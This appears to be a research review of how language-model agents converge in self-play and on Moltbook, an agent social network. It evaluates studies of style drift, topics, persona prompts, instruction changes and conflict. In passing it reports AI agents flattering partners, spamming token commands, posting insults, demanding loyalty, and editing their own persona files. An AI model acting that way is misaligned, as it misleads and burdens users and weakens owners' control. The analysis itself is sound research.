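GPT-4.1 nano has almost the opposite habit. In self-play, it settles into acknowledging its partner's point and restating it in nearly the same words each time. A model that builds its replies from its partner's last message will take on some of its partner's style. This is an interpretation of a few transcripts, and Ko and Geiping did not test what makes a model resistant or easily influenced.

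Debaters that became more alike didn't always agree. After each turn, they filled in a questionnaire about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral positions, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok's messages as supporter and opponent grew similar, but its positions stayed apart. Even without assigned sides, the models settled at different positions, with Grok more supportive of the proposals and Haiku slightly against them.

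### Spiritual endings in other families

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) used open-ended self-play instead of debates on a set topic, running five dialogues with each of seven models. A prompt told both agents they were free to explore anything. Each dialogue then began with "Hello!" and ran for 60 messages.

The endpoints again clustered by model, with some overlap. Lopez-Sola and colleagues plotted the messages on the two axes along which they varied most. From turn 20 onward, the model's identity accounted for 72% of the variation along the second axis, but the two axes together captured only 16% of the total variation between messages. GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 were less consistent than the other models, and each of their dialogues developed differently.

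A language model then sorted the dialogues into six phases, the last two of which correspond to spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. In one dialogue, two copies of Grok ended up following the filings in a court case. In another, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano went from writing a myth to making a PDF of it.

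This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the bliss pattern was gone by the 4.5 generation, probably because the definitions differ. Anthropic counted long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quiet, meditative endings such as "In profound gratitude and peaceful silence". In Ko and Geiping's study, Claude Opus 4.5 drifted in a similar direction, with lines like "Stillness shared". Sonnet 4.5 also classified the finished dialogues, including its own.

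Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue, not from a particular model or prompt. Models from four developers reach it, which counts against a cause specific to Claude. But three of the seven models mostly don't reach it, and DeepSeek's results suggest that the prompt matters a lot. All five of its ordinary dialogues reached the spiritual phases. Three dialogues that kept the same prompt but opened with an arithmetic problem did not, and neither did two in which the prompt made the agents tax accountants (in one case, accountants who help clients evade taxes). A single sentence about identity may be enough to keep a model away from its usual ending, although each type of accountant was tested in only one dialogue.

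A conversation can also affect what a model writes next. Six models each answered surveys about their view of the world with a finished dialogue still in context. On average, they described the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than they had without the dialogue. Several moved away from mechanistic explanations and towards the idea that truth is relative. The opening prompt alone caused some of this shift, and the dialogues added to it. The models largely kept their relative order on the questions about how good and safe the world is, so many of the differences between them remained despite the shared drift. Haiku declined all 42 questions of one survey after its dialogue but answered all of them without it.

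### From two agents to a network

If each model has its own endpoint, a mixed network might keep several styles, or the most resistant model might draw the others towards its own. The toy equation allows some of both. Suppose that agents respond to the average of a common feed instead of one partner, and that a tenth of the posts come from agents with $r=0.5$ and $h=1$ and the rest from agents with $r=0.9$ and $h=0$. The feed settles at 0.36, with the resistant agents at 0.68 and the others at 0.32, so the minority pulls the majority towards its own style but the two groups remain distinct.

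The calculation simplifies real conversations by following a single trait. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, most of the movement was off the line between the two models' endpoints. Much of that movement was ordinary variation between topics, but one number per model still leaves out a lot. Which model has the most influence also depends on the trait. Haiku had the most effect on meta-commentary, but Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini raised their partners' flattery the most. A network might therefore pick up one habit from Claude and another from Gemini.

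The debates support the coexistence of several styles better than a takeover by one. Each debater spent 20 turns with a single partner, much closer contact than most agents on Moltbook have, yet on average more than three quarters of the distance between models remained. It is hard to predict a winner from these results because Haiku's lead comes from five partners, most of them small or inexpensive models, and Anthropic's comparison of its own models shows that conversational habits can change from one version to the next.

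Agents on a network might not reach these endpoints at all. Threads on Moltbook are mostly short and agents' sessions often restart, so a small bias has little chance to build up. Many agents also have a persona or a task that might redirect them, as the accountant prompt and the arithmetic problem seem to have redirected DeepSeek. But Opus 4 sometimes reached spiritual bliss even in the middle of a task. Bias could also build up through a feed, though more slowly than in a long thread, because agents read each other's posts before writing their own.

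The make-up of the network also matters, because a model that produces most of the posts could set the tone even if it is easy to influence. Finding out which model's convention wins in a group would require experiments with groups. In all of these studies, the researchers decided who talked to whom, but on a network, agents can choose whom to follow and answer. If copies of one model mostly chose one another, their conversations would be closer to self-play than to mixed play, and the differences between models would be more likely to last.

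## Have the agents on Moltbook converged on shared themes and style?

Agents on Moltbook read and answer one another every day, so any shared tendency towards certain subjects or habits might show up there. Convergence can mean that agents post about the same themes, write in the same style, or become more like one another over time. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others, and some studies that seem to disagree have measured different ones.

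### What the agents post about

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the titles of 106,136 English-language posts from Moltbook's first week. Software grouped the titles into 150 clusters by embedding similarity. Two of the researchers then reviewed each cluster's keywords and sample posts and combined the clusters into six themes.

| Theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
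| Consciousness and the agent's own identity | 30.9% |
| Code and tools | 22.0% |
| Tokens and trading | 18.0% |
| Greetings and community rituals | 15.7% |
| Security | 8.0% |
| Helping humans | 5.4% |

Many of the identity posts are about memory. One agent described waking up each morning without memories and checking its diary to find out who it was. Posts about tools often treat the same limitation as an engineering problem, with designs for notes that survive a reset. The greetings have their own vocabulary (hatching, molting, lobster emoji).

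*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covered a slightly longer period, up to 18 February, and the 100 largest submolts. Philosophy and opinion made up only 10.3% of the posts that could be assigned to a subject, behind science and technology (28.0%) and economy and finance (22.8%). These results conflict with the table mostly because the categories differ. Dube and colleagues recorded separately whether a topic was about the agents themselves. Such topics accounted for 21.3% of all posts and about a quarter of science and technology posts. They made up 10.4% of topics, so agents wrote about twice as much on them as on an average topic. Still, 62.9% of posts were on topics with no clear reference to agents or people.

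*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) analysed 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and found much the same subjects: cryptocurrency, identity and memory, philosophy and religion, and the running of the platform, such as karma and error reports. This agreement gives more confidence in the methods, but all three teams studied the same few weeks.

Some of the larger submolts specialise. Li, Ma and colleagues classed 73% of the posts in the philosophy submolt as about consciousness and identity, and 70% of those in the trading submolt as about tokens. But 70.2% of all posts were in one submolt, general, which had no dominant subject. The specialised submolts may also be exceptions, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that most communities contain every topic in similar proportions.

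None of these teams knew which model wrote each post, so they couldn't separate the effect of a shared model from the effects of the site's instructions, the default persona or being on a website about agents.

### How a stable average can hide varied posts

A few popular themes could eventually narrow to one. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for this trend in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts to get a centroid, then compared the centroids of different days. After the first burst of activity, the cosine similarity between any two days' centroids stayed close to 1, but the average cosine similarity between individual posts stayed low.

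The two results are compatible because of how averaging works. If every embedding $v$ has length 1, the average similarity between the posts of day $i$ and those of day $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{N_iN_j}\sum_{p}\sum_{q} v_p\cdot v_q \;=\; c_i\cdot c_j \;=\; \lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert c_j\rVert\cos(c_i,c_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of posts in a day and $c$ is the centroid. Posts that point in different directions partly cancel out, which leaves a short centroid. Two short centroids can still point the same way. A newspaper with the same mix of sport, politics and weather every day has a constant average in this sense, although a match report is nothing like a forecast.

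The quick settling may not even require any change in what agents wrote. Suppose that the mix of subjects never changes and that two random posts have an average similarity of 0.1. With $N$ posts a day, the cosine between two days' centroids will be about

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9/N}$$

This is 0.53 for 10 posts a day, 0.92 for 100 and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook grew from very few posts a day to tens of thousands within about a week, so the centroids would have seemed to settle in any case. A human forum with a steady mix of subjects would show the same pattern.

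A more useful test in the same study measures how similar each post is to the ten posts most like it from that day. If agents were gathering around ever narrower subjects, this similarity should keep rising. It rose for about three days, while the number of posts was also growing, and then stayed level.

Li, Li and Zhou also tracked when sequences of one to five words first and last appeared. New sequences kept appearing and old ones disappearing, at rates that levelled off well above zero. This rules out a fixed stock of phrases but little else, because any large collection of text will keep producing new five-word sequences.

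### Contact without lasting change

The site's average could stay the same while individual agents moved towards it from all sides. Li, Li and Zhou checked for this by comparing the early and late halves of the history of every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents changed little and did not move in a common direction. They were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

Votes seemed to have no effect either. The researchers took ten posts by an agent and identified the most and least popular 30%. The agent's next ten posts were no closer to its popular posts than chance would predict. To test the influence of other agents, the researchers compared about 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with about 20 it wrote afterward. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were, and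 the results looked much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that an agent's content comes from its underlying model or its initial prompt rather than its social contacts. Their data can't separate the model from the prompt. The results depend mostly on prolific agents, since the comment test needs dozens of posts from each one. An account that repeats an advertisement has no room to adapt. A brief influence would be hard to detect in an average over 20 posts. The random posts are an imperfect control because an agent may have read some of them in its feed without commenting.

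However, Brach and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which agents shifted towards the kinds of post that attract upvotes. Dube and colleagues suggest that a thread influences an agent only while the thread is in its context window, which could explain both short-term imitation and long-term stability.

Li, Li and Zhou also found no lasting leaders. They ranked agents each day by the attention they received, giving more weight to attention from other prominent agents. Only a handful stood out on any day, and these changed from day to day. A stable leader of a site-wide faction should have shown up in these rankings, though a small group's leader might not have.

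### Communities that share their authors

Even if agents keep their own habits, the communities they post in might develop distinct characters, as subreddits do. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five communities that exist under the same names on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, which is for personal confessions. It used 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit, all from the two weeks around Moltbook's launch.

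A classifier trained to tell from a text's words which of the five communities it came from was right for 74.1% of the Reddit texts but only 60.3% of the Moltbook texts. The lower accuracy on Moltbook looks like a sign that language models write alike whatever the subject.

However, 33.8% of the Moltbook agents had posted or commented in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues kept only authors who appeared in a single community, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook but barely changed on Reddit (73.5%). The overlap between the communities' most distinctive words also fell on Moltbook, from 0.340 to 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was below Reddit's.

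A small example shows how shared authors can produce this effect. Suppose that a philosophy forum and a trading forum have 100 posts each. In each forum, 40 posts come from specialists who write only there and keep to the subject. The other 60 come from one agent that posts the same kind of musing about memory in both places. A classifier can place all of the specialists' posts but has to guess where the generalist's belong, so its accuracy is

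$$0.4\times 1+0.6\times 0.5=0.7$$

Removing the generalist raises accuracy to 100%, even though the specialists' posts are unchanged. Reddit is closer to a case where the generalist writes only one post in each forum and specialists write the other 99. Accuracy would then be 99.5% before the generalist is removed.

Removing shared authors can also overcorrect. Suppose a trading specialist ends every post with the same slogan. Once every remaining agent belongs to a single forum, the classifier can use the slogan to identify the forum without learning anything about trading. Goyal and colleagues don't mention putting all of each author's texts in either the training set or the test set, so this may have raised the 80.2%. The result is good evidence that shared authorship blurs Moltbook's communities, but weaker evidence that they are otherwise as distinct in topic as Reddit's.

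A few agents can also dominate a community, so its apparent culture may reflect one agent's settings. In Moltbook's technology submolt, five agents wrote 78.5% of the replies to other comments, and one of them wrote 35.6%, according to *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026).

Size partly explains the overlap in authors, because five communities are a large part of a new site like Moltbook but a tiny part of Reddit. But when Goyal and colleagues looked only at the most active Reddit users, matching the number of Moltbook agents, Reddit's overlap was still only about 2.4%.

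### A common style and some unusual voices

The same comparison shows that the agents share a style that sets them apart from people. On average, their texts contain longer words and fewer emotional ones. Despite the posts about identity, "I" and related words made up 1.8% of the words in Moltbook posts and 6.6% in Reddit posts. A classifier correctly identified whether a text came from Moltbook or Reddit 95.2% of the time. It was still 89% to 95% accurate on a community excluded from its training, so it wasn't relying only on the subject.

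This fits the laboratory finding that different models write more alike than different people do. It doesn't show that agents grew more alike on Moltbook, because they may have written this way from their first post. Agents also aren't more uniform than people in every respect. In offmychest, they used emotional terms such as "grief" in a narrower range of contexts than people did, but in philosophy they used the central terms in a wider range.

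Individual agents were nevertheless easier to recognise than individual people. Goyal and colleagues trained another classifier to identify which of 50 prolific writers from each site wrote a text. It was right 89.6% of the time for agents and 45.8% for people. With ten texts from each writer, the figures were 80.0% and 30.4%, so the gap isn't just due to agents writing more. Favourite topics don't fully explain it either, since accuracy was 48.6% for agents and 14.7% for people when the classifier used only eight measures of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

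Agents can share a style and still be recognisable as individuals because each one writes consistently. An agent's posts varied 36% less in length than a person's. An agent that always writes three short paragraphs is easy to tell from one that always writes a single line, even if both use the same vocabulary.

The plot of the authors' styles suggests another reason. Most agents form a tight central group, with a minority scattered far outside it, while Reddit users are spread more evenly. The 50 authors in the test may include many of these outliers, so ordinary agents could be much harder to tell apart. It is also unclear whether a recognisable style comes from the model, the persona or a posting script.

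### Topics and ties over six months

These studies mostly cover February 2026, when Moltbook was new. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) follows the site until the end of July and compares it with an equally long period on Reddit starting in January 2008, when Reddit began to let users create their own communities.

Moltbook's communities, called submolts, were less distinct from one another than Reddit's. The comparison used the average embedding of up to 200 post titles from each community. The distance between two communities' averages (1 minus their cosine similarity) was 0.615 on Moltbook and 0.662 on Reddit. The difference is modest but statistically solid, and it grew towards the end of the period as submolts became less distinct. Titles within a submolt were also more alike than those within a Reddit community. Submolt names were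 worse guides to content, with a distance between name and content of 0.552, compared with 0.461 on Reddit, and that distance increased over time.

This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues' finding that Moltbook's communities can be at least as distinct as Reddit's. But they found this only after removing agents active in several communities, while Di Ciocco and colleagues kept those agents in. Shared authorship could explain some of the lower distinctness in both studies. The choice of Reddit data also matters, because many Reddit titles in 2008 introduced links to outside websites, which would have made the titles more varied.

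The two studies also report findings about how widely agents spread their activity that can both be true, though they appear to conflict. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that agents concentrate their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users do, while Goyal and colleagues found that agent communities share far more of their authors. An agent with 95 comments in general, three in philosophy and two in technology is highly concentrated in one community, but still counts as an author shared by two of the five communities in Goyal and colleagues' study.

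Di Ciocco and colleagues then asked whether agents move between communities on related subjects. They linked communities that shared more commenters than chance would predict, grouped the linked communities into clusters, and measured how similar the content was within each cluster. On Reddit the average similarity was 0.609, compared with 0.344 when they shuffled the communities' content at random. On Moltbook it was 0.426, compared with 0.347. Shared interests therefore seem to explain agents' choice of communities much less than people's.

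Agents' links to one another form clusters. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents divide into groups more clearly than in random networks where each agent keeps the same number of links. But few of these links seem to be mutual. In *The Synthetic Social Graph*, Cha and Kim (2026) examined two weeks in April and found that when one agent had commented on another's post, the second had also commented on one of the first's posts in only 3.8% of cases.

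Cha and Kim compare this with 10% to 30% in human communities, although those figures come from other platforms and periods. Their measure also misses some exchanges, because it doesn't count an author's replies to comments under its own post. In 23.5% of the pairs, one agent had commented on the other at least three times, so agents do return to the same authors. Di Ciocco and colleagues likewise found fewer mutual exchanges on Moltbook than on early Reddit, and more cases of one agent commenting on two others that neither commented back nor interacted with each other.

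The autonomy submolt is an exception. About 26 authors wrote its 412 posts, and 17.1% of the comment links there were mutual, compared with 3.3% overall. Of the communities in these studies, it comes closest to a tight-knit group. But that doesn't make it a faction, and one owner could be running several of its members.

Cha and Kim also tracked 50 four-word phrases across communities. One of them, "i think this is", appeared in the general community and then in four others within five hours. This doesn't show that a style spread from one agent to another, because the phrase is so ordinary that agents with similar models, or people, would use it independently.

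### Which kinds of convergence hold up?

There is fairly good evidence that agents on Moltbook converged on themes in the sense that a few broad subjects took up much of the site from the start. There is less evidence that they are converging on a single subject. The overall mix of subjects looked steady in February. Communities had become less distinct by July, but this could happen if each took on the same wide mix.

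Spam makes the share of posts about tokens hard to interpret. The top-ranked topic in Brach and colleagues' analysis was minting, in which agents post short commands to create units of a token. A few operators running scripts could produce many of these posts even if few other agents were interested in cryptocurrency. Cha and Kim found that by April, 136 accounts were writing 31% of all posts. The problem is worse in comments. Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of comments as pleasantries, promotion or generic replies, compared with 4.7% of posts.

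People also influenced the themes. Agents that follow OpenClaw's schedule post at regular intervals, and a human prompt disrupts that pattern. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to trace the stories that made Moltbook famous, in which agents seemed to become conscious, start religions and declare hostility to humanity. Li concluded that the stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. Viral posts are a small part of the site, so Li's finding doesn't overturn the 30.9% figure for consciousness and identity, but some of the other posts may also have begun with an owner's request.

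The evidence for a common style is stronger. Human prompting is less of a problem here, because the model still generates the wording when a person chooses the subject. Text that people wrote themselves probably hides some of the common style, since it would make the agents look more varied and more human than they are. Repetitive spam makes texts look more alike, but the main differences in style from Reddit remained when Goyal and colleagues removed the most active 1% of authors from each site. There is no evidence that the style became more uniform over time, or that agents on the same model share more of it than agents on different models.

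Individual agents show little sign of becoming more alike. Scripted accounts probably make agents look more stable than they are, because a script repeats itself whatever other agents do. Human owners could hide stability by rewriting a persona or taking over an account, which can change its posts abruptly. Li, Li and Zhou found little change of any kind, which suggests that such interventions were rare or too small to alter what most regular posters wrote about.

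## Do persona prompts or platform instructions shape behaviour on Moltbook?

Individual agents on Moltbook post consistently, which could be due to their persona prompts, the instructions the site sends to all of them, or their underlying models. Since the persona files and model settings are private, outside researchers instead use each agent's short public bio and the Wayback Machine's archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, which show how the instructions changed over time. Zerhoudi and colleagues used both in their study of 1.3 million posts from the 40 days up to 9 March 2026.

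### Public bios and private personas

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62.0% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, and 18.3% as helpers or assistants. Only 2.1% ever posted in a community that matched the topic of their bio. The researchers conclude that identity on Moltbook has almost no connection with behaviour.

The mismatch may have a simpler explanation in the site's instructions. In all 41 archived copies of the files, every example of how to post used the general community, and 83.9% of owners had agents that were active in only one community. An agent with a bio about chess that posted about chess in the general community would probably count as a mismatch, even though its posts fit its bio.

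Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared the words in bios and posts, using the Jaccard index. This divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average was 2.3%, but this is weak evidence of a mismatch because most bios are short taglines, and the index is always low when one text is much shorter than the other. If a bio has five different words and a post has 100, the index is only 5% even when every word of the bio appears in the post. The index also doesn't count synonyms as matches, as the study acknowledges.

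*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used embedding similarity instead, which can capture related meanings. Its data covers 148,000 agents over Moltbook's first month, but this analysis includes only the 22% with bios of at least 50 characters. The study paired posts and comments with the bios of random agents and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. With the agents' real bios, 5.8% of posts exceeded the threshold, barely more than the 5% expected by chance, and 11.0% of comments did, about twice the chance rate.

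Generic bios make this test hard to pass. If most agents describe themselves as AI assistants, a random agent's bio will often fit a post as well as the author's own. A post that falls below the threshold is less similar to its author's bio than the closest 5% of random pairs are to each other, but it may still be related to the bio.

The match between agents' bios and their posts also weakened as they kept posting. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between an agent's bio and everything it had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Feng and colleagues then compared the posts of 9,214 agents before and after each one's most upvoted post. For 71% of them, the later posts were less similar to the bio, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as rewards drawing agents away from their personas.

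Both declines could have a more ordinary cause. New agents often introduce themselves, and an introduction will resemble a bio more than later posts on other subjects do. If similarity falls over time anyway, splitting an agent's history at almost any post will show a decline. The study doesn't compare splitting at the most upvoted post with splitting at a random one. A flood of token-minting commands on 9 February could also have lowered similarity for the agents that joined in.

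An agent's bio is separate from its persona prompt. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes owners using private files to set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules, with varying strictness. The bio may be a line the agent wrote when it registered. Some agents can also edit their own persona file, SOUL.md, so an agent could depart from an old bio while closely following its current persona.

Private roles seem to influence posts. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a prolific agent called eudaemon_0, which wrote mostly about how agents can trust one another. Its job for its owner was to build a security tool for communication between agents. Dube and colleagues read a sample of 300 posts and found that 103 were about the agent's own work. Such posts might look unrelated to a bio that says "AI assistant", even if they follow directly from the owner's files.

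Wilson and colleagues tested personas more directly by writing the persona files themselves. Their agents used the same model and checklist but had different personas. The number of communities each agent posted in ranged from four to nine, and the contrarian agent favoured places for debate, such as philosophy. The experiment had only one agent per persona, but it suggests that personas may shape behaviour even though bios did not predict it.

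The study of bios also bears on whether one person might own a group of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 Twitter accounts linked to agents, only eight of which controlled more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71.1% of the accounts had a default picture and no bio, and the median account had no followers. One person could have created many such accounts, so separate Twitter accounts don't establish that agents have different owners.

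### Mixed communities and local norms

If bios don't predict where agents post, the communities might still have distinct characters. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and measured how mixed each community was with Shannon entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of posts on topic $i$:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{13}p_i\log p_i$$

A community's topic entropy is 0 when all its posts are on the same topic and highest when all topics are equally common. Of the 863 communities with at least ten posts, 92.5% scored 2.0 or more, and the study describes these as containing every topic in roughly equal proportions. Only 12 scored below 1.0, and the travel community had no posts about travel.

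A community can reach 2.0 without being so evenly mixed. Four equally common topics are enough with base-2 logarithms, and between seven and eight are enough with natural logarithms. In a typical community, the most common topic accounted for 23% of posts, three times its share under an equal split, so most communities were mixed, but not evenly.

A community can mix topics and still have its own way of posting. Feng and colleagues looked for posting norms in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. They grouped each community's posts by embedding similarity, then asked a language model whether the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster followed a format specific to the community, such as a required opening tag. The model identified at least one such cluster in 130 communities (68.8%).

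This is good evidence of repeated formats, but weaker evidence that agents adopted them from one another. The posts nearest the centre are the most alike, so choosing them favours templates. One agent running a script could produce all ten posts, and the study doesn't report how many authors each cluster had. Even if several agents used the same format, they could have copied it from a shared instruction file.

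The agents' complaints look more like a social norm. Over half of the posts in the dataset were commands for a token system called mbc-20. The researchers found 886 posts about this system in communities unrelated to tokens, and classed 305 of them as complaints. One agent protested that minting spam had left "zero actual conversations". Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had both token commands and discussion of them, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussion but no commands.

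Feng and colleagues call this enforcement across community boundaries, but a complaint isn't enforcement unless it has some consequence for the spammer. The complaints were also rare compared with the roughly 600,000 token commands in the dataset. The agents objected to a kind of post, and the study doesn't show that those who complained supported one another or saw themselves as a group.

### Six changes to the instructions

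Moltbook sends the same files to every agent, so a change to them works like an experiment on the whole site. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the files, found six changes, and examined activity in the seven days before and after each one, but only four days after the last.

| Date | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
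| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits during an agent's first 24 hours | First-day posts and comments fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle before posting, and looser rules on following | Daily posts rose by 160% |
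| About 1 March | New checklist with fewer steps | Daily posts fell by 48% |

They conclude from these results that hard constraints work immediately, whereas soft guidance has little effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. A checklist step probably does influence agents more than a suggestion in another file. But all agents received each change at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and something else that happened that week could have produced the same result.

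New rules on Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day. Average first-day activity fell from 32.91 posts and comments to 3.96, but the average number of posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. Average comments must therefore have fallen from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit of 20. The limit could explain this drop only if a few very prolific newcomers had written nearly all the earlier comments.

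A change in the kind of agent joining could also explain it. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the week before to 68,629 in the week after, when token commands surged. Agents that joined to mint tokens would have had little reason to comment. Comments also fell across the whole site, from a peak of 2.2 million a day to under 10,000, although the new limits didn't apply to established agents.

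The figures for the cryptocurrency ban have a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts in general fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Dividing the counts by the shares gives about 59,400 posts a day before the ban and 11,700 after it, so posts on other subjects must have fallen by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500. The ban didn't apply to those posts, so most of the fall in cryptocurrency posts probably had some other cause, such as the end of the token flood.

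After the puzzle arrived, posting more than doubled and the share of posts marked as spam nearly doubled. Looser rules on following took effect at the same time and could have contributed. Posting later fell 48% from this unusually high level but remained above its level before the puzzle.

The last change is the best test of whether agents follow the checklist, because the new version made replying to activity on their own posts the first priority. The share of threads in which the post's author took part fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.7%. The new checklist also included an instruction to upvote what they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Four days may be too short to see an effect, and the study counts days up to 5 March as "before" even though the new file probably appeared around 1 March. So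 far, these results don't support the claim that agents do whatever the checklist includes.

### Does what survives belong to the model?

Zerhoudi and colleagues use the same six changes to infer what the underlying models contribute. Uniform bios, a flattering tone and similar vocabulary across communities persisted through every change, so they attribute these traits to the models. Posting volume, spam and upvotes varied, so they attribute these to the instructions.

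Other things besides the models stayed the same when the posting limit changed. Many agents kept the same default SOUL.md, OpenClaw kept supplying its own long system prompt, and parts of Moltbook's instructions didn't change, including the use of "general" in every example. Any of these could produce a trait that survives the new limit, so its survival doesn't show that the models caused it.

The six changes also didn't try to alter most of the traits that survived them. None told agents to rewrite their bios, disagree more or use different words in different communities. These traits would have persisted whether they came from the model, the persona or the unchanged instructions, so their persistence doesn't show which of these produced them. The researchers also judged vocabulary by reading posts rather than formally measuring it, so it's hard to know whether it stayed the same.

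Post authors' absence from their own threads is explained inconsistently, in one place as a model trait because it persisted, and in another as a result of the missing checklist step. Both explanations could be partly true, but then this behaviour can't be cleanly divided into what the instructions explain and what the model explains.

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues also suggests that a persona can make the same model much more or less agreeable, though the model seems to matter too. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, phrases associated with disagreement ranged from 3.2 to 32.7 per 100 sentences, depending on the persona. With the default persona, they ranged from 10.8 to 20.2 across five models.

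An instruction's effect may also depend on the model. Under the same checklist, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 agents posted only in the general community, while the Gemini agent posted in eight communities. The difference in their scheduled prompts may partly explain this.

A better test on the live site would follow agents whose owners switch them to a different model. Dube and colleagues reproduce a post about one such switch, in which an agent says it was Claude Opus 4.5 an hour earlier and is now Kimi K2.5. If owners shared the dates of these switches, researchers could check whether agents that kept the same persona changed their tone and choice of communities afterwards.

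### How rare is conflict?

Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 0.01% of the relations between messages on Moltbook as conflict, 34.2% as support for the earlier message and 1.3% as rephrasing of it. The very low rate of conflict seems to be strong evidence against factions, but the classifier was trained on human debates and social media, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate it is on text written by agents.

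Feng and colleagues defined conflict more narrowly, counting only insults, personal attacks and similar hostility, and told their language model judge not to count disagreement. Even so, 3.6% of the comments under non-hostile posts met their definition, several hundred times the share the other study found with its broader definition. Both figures depend on automated labels, but the gap is too large for different samples alone to explain.

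Other results from Zerhoudi and colleagues also make 0.01% look too low. Using a separate method, they labelled 3.1% of posts and comments as toxic, a category that covers harassment, insults and hate speech. Among items about politics, the share was 35.6%. An insult isn't necessarily a counterargument, so the classifier could be correctly excluding some of this hostility. But it probably misses disagreement that agents phrase politely or indirectly.

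Open hostility still seems to be less common on Moltbook than among people. Feng and colleagues found about as much of it in Moltbook's posts as in Reddit's, but much less in Moltbook's comments than in Reddit's. Most hostile comments on Moltbook received no reply, and most of the replies were neutral, which they describe as withdrawal instead of escalation.

Most comments on Moltbook go unanswered, so a lack of replies to hostile comments is weak evidence that agents avoid hostility. The study would need to show that hostile comments get fewer replies than friendly ones, and it doesn't report that comparison.

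Hostility did cluster within threads. It made up 13.7% of comments under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Where an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of later ones were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. The researchers call this contagion, which would be a form of social influence. But the same pattern could appear if a divisive subject provoked several agents independently, or if a single hostile agent wrote many of the comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that one agent other than the post's author wrote more than half the comments in 39.5% of threads with comments.

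Neither study shows whether agents direct their hostility at outsiders and spare their own group, which is what would matter for identifying a faction. Factional language alone can be misleading. Dube and colleagues reproduce a post in which an agent called KingMolt demanded that others kneel, subscribe to its community and pledge loyalty. The replies they highlight were generic congratulations, an advertisement and a recruitment message for a rival. Nothing in these replies suggests that KingMolt had gained followers, and its owner could have scripted the post.

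### What an agent has in front of it

Dube and colleagues argue that a thread influences an agent only while it is in the agent's context window. To support this, they inspected the software and files of one OpenClaw agent, Corvus, and counted the tokens that went into the window each time Corvus wrote. The fixed material came to about 25,300 tokens: 9,600 for the system prompt, 8,000 for descriptions of available tools, 3,750 for a record of activity on Moltbook, 3,430 for persona, memory and other configuration files, and 500 for the site's instructions.

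A post of 200 tokens would make up less than 0.8% of the total. The persona and instructions load again at the next visit, but the post is gone by then unless the agent made a note of it. Agents that read the same feed can therefore write similar things for a while without learning anything from one another.

This account also explains how a subject could spread across the site even if no agent remembers it for long, because each new post puts the subject back into other agents' context windows.

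However, the token counts don't show how much each part influences the output. The persona and identity files make up only 710 tokens, or about 3% of the fixed material, and the site's instructions about 2%, but Dube and colleagues regard both as major influences, partly because models tend to give more weight to text near the beginning of a prompt. A short post can matter just as much if the agent's task is to answer it.

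They also attribute the many posts about agents' own existence to the persona files. This is plausible, but they didn't change the files to see whether such posts became less common. Their automated labels for whether a post was about agents, people or something else matched the human majority only 35.3% of the time.

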